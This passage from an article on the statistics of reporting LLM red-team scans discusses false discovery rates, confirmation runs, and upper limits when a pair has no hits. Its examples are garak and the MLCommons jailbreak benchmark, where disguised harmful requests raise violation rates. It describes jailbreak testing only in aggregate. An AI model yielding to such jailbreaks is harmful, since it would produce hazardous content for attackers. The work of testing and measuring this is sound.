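| Not confirmed | 14 pairs |
| Failure size the scan could detect | Chance of confirmation: 79% for a pair that fails on 5% of outputs, 32% at 3%, about 1% at 1% |

The 23 confirmed weaknesses and the four single failures are all real. Of the 14 unconfirmed pairs, 13 are sound and one is weak. The weak pair fell short in the second run, and its three hits happened to be detector mistakes. Two more weaknesses never reached eight hits in the first run.

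The binomial test uses 2.3%, the cautious end of the interval for the false-positive rate. With 2.0%, nine hits would have been enough.

A report should say whether its claim covers only the prompts in the scan or all prompts of that kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes this distinction for benchmarks, and notes that two models may differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of similar ones. In *Ilan Strauss and Tim O’Reilly ask* (2025), a discussion on a statistics blog, one contributor describes a systematic study of machine-learning benchmarks in which sampling noise in the test set was the largest source of variation. A report should therefore give the number of prompts separately from the number of generations.

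The entry for the correction has to name the tests it covers as well as the method. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, lists the main tests that its Benjamini-Hochberg correction includes, labels the others exploratory and gives their uncorrected p-values. Readers can then discount the exploratory results or redo the correction with a different set of tests.

### What the 95% and the 5% refer to

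A pair with ten hits in the second run has just enough to be listed as a confirmed weakness. The 95% interval for its hit rate runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. This interval applies only to that pair's rate. If the tester repeated the run many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The 5% FDR is about the whole list, and it holds only on average over many scans.

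Neither figure is the probability that this finding is real, which also depends on how many weaknesses the model has. In the invented scan, where a tenth of the pairs are weak, a flagged pair with exactly ten hits in the second run has about a 97% chance of being real. If three of the 300 pairs were weak, the same ten hits would give a 78% chance. With 16 hits, the chance is above 99.9% in both cases. Nobody knows the share of weak pairs in a real scan, so a report that gives such a probability should state the share it assumes.

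Intervals from the first run are misleading for the pairs it flagged. A sound pair with nine or more hits gets a 95% interval that lies entirely above its true hit rate of 2%. About five of the 13 sound pairs on the list have that many hits, so roughly 40% of the 13 intervals miss the true value instead of 5%. Intervals from the second run do not have this problem.

Readers who scan a long table for the worst results need wider intervals. Arawjo's evalstats automatically widens the intervals for comparisons between models and marks the models that are statistically tied. garak has a tool that recalculates the intervals in an existing report at a different confidence level. For 300 simultaneous intervals, that level is 99.983%. Fewer than one of the default 10,000 bootstrap resamples then falls beyond each end of an interval, so the user also has to raise the number of resamples, for example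 to a million.

### Pairs without hits

If a pair has a true hit rate of p, the chance of no hits in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a scan finds no hits in n outputs, the 95% upper limit on the hit rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 200 outputs, the limit is 1.5%. The failure rate may be higher than this if the detector misses some failures, so the limit should be divided by the detector's sensitivity. If several outputs come from the same prompt, n has to be the effective sample size.

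| What the calculation allows for | Highest failure rate compatible with no hits in 200 outputs |
|---|---|
| Chance only | 1.5% |
| Also a detector that catches 90% of failures | 1.7% |
| Also five generations per prompt with a correlation of 0.5 | 4.9% |
| Also 300 such limits that must all hold at once | 14% |

The last row replaces 3/n with about 8.7/n because the allowed chance of error for each pair is 0.05/300 instead of 0.05. The third row is the appropriate one for a single pair in a scan of 40 prompts with five generations each, if answers to the same prompt are as similar as that row assumes. Its limit of 4.9% is just below the 5% failure rate of the weak pairs in the invented scan. A report can state this in one line: "No hits in 200 scored outputs; failure rates above 4.9% excluded with 95% confidence."

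The limit depends on how many outputs the detector scored. garak leaves outputs that a detector could not score out of the total and counts them separately. If a provider's filter blocks 150 of 200 answers and the detector finds no failures in the other 50, the upper limit on the failure rate is already about 6%, before any allowance for failures the detector missed. If the detector could score nothing, garak's breakdown by type of request shows 0 out of 0. This means that the model never gave a usable answer, so it would be wrong to count the result as a pass.

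When a scan uses a fallible detector, most clean rows have some hits. A sound pair in the invented scan averages four hits in 200, and four hits give an upper limit of 4.5% on the hit rate. After correcting for the detector's known error rates, the pair's failure rate could still be as high as 2.9%.

The same caution applies to a scan with no findings. Suppose the invented scan's 30 weak pairs failed on 2% of outputs instead of 5%. With the Bonferroni cutoff of 14 hits, each weak pair would have about a 2% chance of being listed, and 55% of scans would find none of the 30. Their reports would look almost the same as one for a sound model. Only the entry on detectable failure size would show that the scan could miss failures this rare, and that entry covers only the kinds of attack in the scan.

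### What garak's reports include

garak records most of the raw material for the checklist. Besides the individual attempts, its main report file holds the counts for each probe-detector pair, whether or not the pair passed. A separate hit log contains only the successful attacks. A reviewer who receives just the hit log can check individual failures but cannot calculate a rate, because the denominator is missing.

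Two settings in the version on NVIDIA's platform affect what a reader can conclude. One hides the groups of probes that passed completely, for a "failures only" view. It is off by default and should stay off in any report that gives the number of findings. The other runs only the faster variants of the probes and is on by default. Evaluators should disclose when a scan used this setting, because the default probe selection is "all", which a reader could easily take to include the slower, more thorough variants.

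garak's documentation describes no correction for the number of pairs, no confirmation run and no calculation of the failure size that a scan could detect. The user has to add all three. garak's file of detector quality scores helps with the entry on detector error, but a scan report should also state whether people or language models labelled the answers.

### The MLCommons benchmark and its paired baseline

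*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* covers more of the checklist. It tested eight models with publicly available weights on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of hazard. Each model received the requests in plain form and then again in versions that known jailbreaks had disguised. Across all models, the judge marked 11.08% of the responses to plain requests as violations, compared with 18.65% under attack. MLCommons calls the difference the Resilience Gap:

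Resilience Gap = share of safe responses at baseline − share of safe responses under attack

The jailbreaks raised the violation rate by 7.57 percentage points, to 18.65%. A reader given only the 18.65% attack success rate might conclude that the jailbreaks caused all those violations, but the rate without any attack was already more than half as high.

A baseline also removes some detector error, because the judge's mistakes largely cancel out if it wrongly flags the same share of harmless responses in both conditions. But disguised requests lead to odd responses, which MLCommons found harder to judge. If a judge wrongly flagged 11% of harmless responses at baseline and 19% under attack, a model that never failed would have a gap of eight percentage points. Three of the eight models had negative gaps, so they appeared safer under attack. MLCommons cannot yet tell whether these models resisted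 the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests or produced responses that the judge misread.

The table of results by hazard has no margins of error. Each baseline rate comes from 192 responses (24 requests to eight models). The rate fell for only one hazard, sexual content, from 20.31% to 17.67%. The baseline figure alone has a standard error of about 2.9 points, even if all 192 responses are independent, so the drop could easily be chance. For violent crime, the rate rose from 1.56%, or three responses, to 16.67%. That rise is far too large to be chance, but detector error could still account for part of it.

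MLCommons is unusually open about its own mistakes. It publishes the judge's poor error rates and discloses that one of the eight models also helped to generate and select the attacks, which may exaggerate that model's gap. It also sensibly withholds each model's results by type of hazard, because with 24 baseline responses per model and hazard, even a model with no violations would have an upper confidence limit of about 12% on its violation rate.

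MLCommons deliberately withholds the attack prompts, because they could help attackers, and the judge's instructions, because developers could use them to tune a model to score well with the judge. Authorised auditors can see both. A company with similar concerns can publish a summary and give reviewers the full table of pairs.

### Official guidance on uncertainty

The closest thing to an international standard is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its guidance covers much of the checklist:

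- standard errors or confidence intervals for results
- a power calculation, where possible, to choose the number of test items
- a comparison of the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample
- records of the model version, provider and settings, with full logs from both the model and the judge
- separate test items for tuning the evaluation and for the final result, a practice for which it refers readers to a protocol from the UK AI Security Institute

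It recommends validating the judge but does not ask evaluators to account for the judge's error rates in the final interval, and it does not discuss corrections for multiple tests. It excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results, so it does not formally cover vulnerability scans, although most of its advice applies to them.

The network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as voluntary guidance on benchmarks, and one of the draft's three main parts covers analysing and reporting results. The public could comment until 31 March 2026, and NIST expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

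The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has more force but is less specific about statistics. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to a model's systemic risks, explain how they ran and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The European Commission says this chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The requirement to include all relevant results is valuable because it prevents companies from reporting only the favourable ones.

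The code requires evaluations to have "internal validity", but it mentions large samples, statistical significance and power only as examples of how a company might demonstrate this. It sets no error rate and does not require companies to correct for the number of tests. The five samples would also be of little use for checking a scan, because if a model fails on 5% of outputs, five random outputs have only a 23% chance of including a failure. A reviewer would learn much more from five random hits from each reported pair.

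RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) compiles practices, from test design to documentation, that could help companies meet the same standards of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A tester who fully follows the network's guidance and the EU code could still report "41 vulnerabilities found", with an interval for every pair, and leave readers unaware that about a third of those findings are false.

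### A version in two sentences

An executive who must approve a release may not read a 14-row table. A long error statement can even do harm if readers take it for legal boilerplate and learn to skip it. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) names accessibility, reproducibility and accountability as the three central problems in current evaluation reports, and proposes a short standard summary. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) urges NIST to consider non-technical readers, since evaluation results increasingly influence insurance and regulatory decisions.

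The objection is a good reason to put a short version first, but it does not justify leaving out the error rates. For the invented scan, two sentences are enough:

> The scan ran 300 tests and confirmed 23 weaknesses on new prompts. The method used keeps false findings to an average of 5% or less of the weaknesses it lists. A human reader also found one failure in each of four other tests. The scan would miss about one in five weaknesses that affect 5% of answers and about two in three that affect 3%, so a test without a finding does not show that the model is safe.

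The words "on average" need to stay, or readers will think the 5% is guaranteed for this list. Versions, settings and sample sizes can move to the full page, where engineers and reviewers will look for them. The EU code uses a similar arrangement, with a full report for the AI Office and, where necessary, a published summary.

A tester who has not measured the detector's errors cannot state an error rate. A short summary could then read: "The scan flagged 41 of 300 tests. Nobody has measured how often the detector is wrong, so we don't know how many of the 41 are false."
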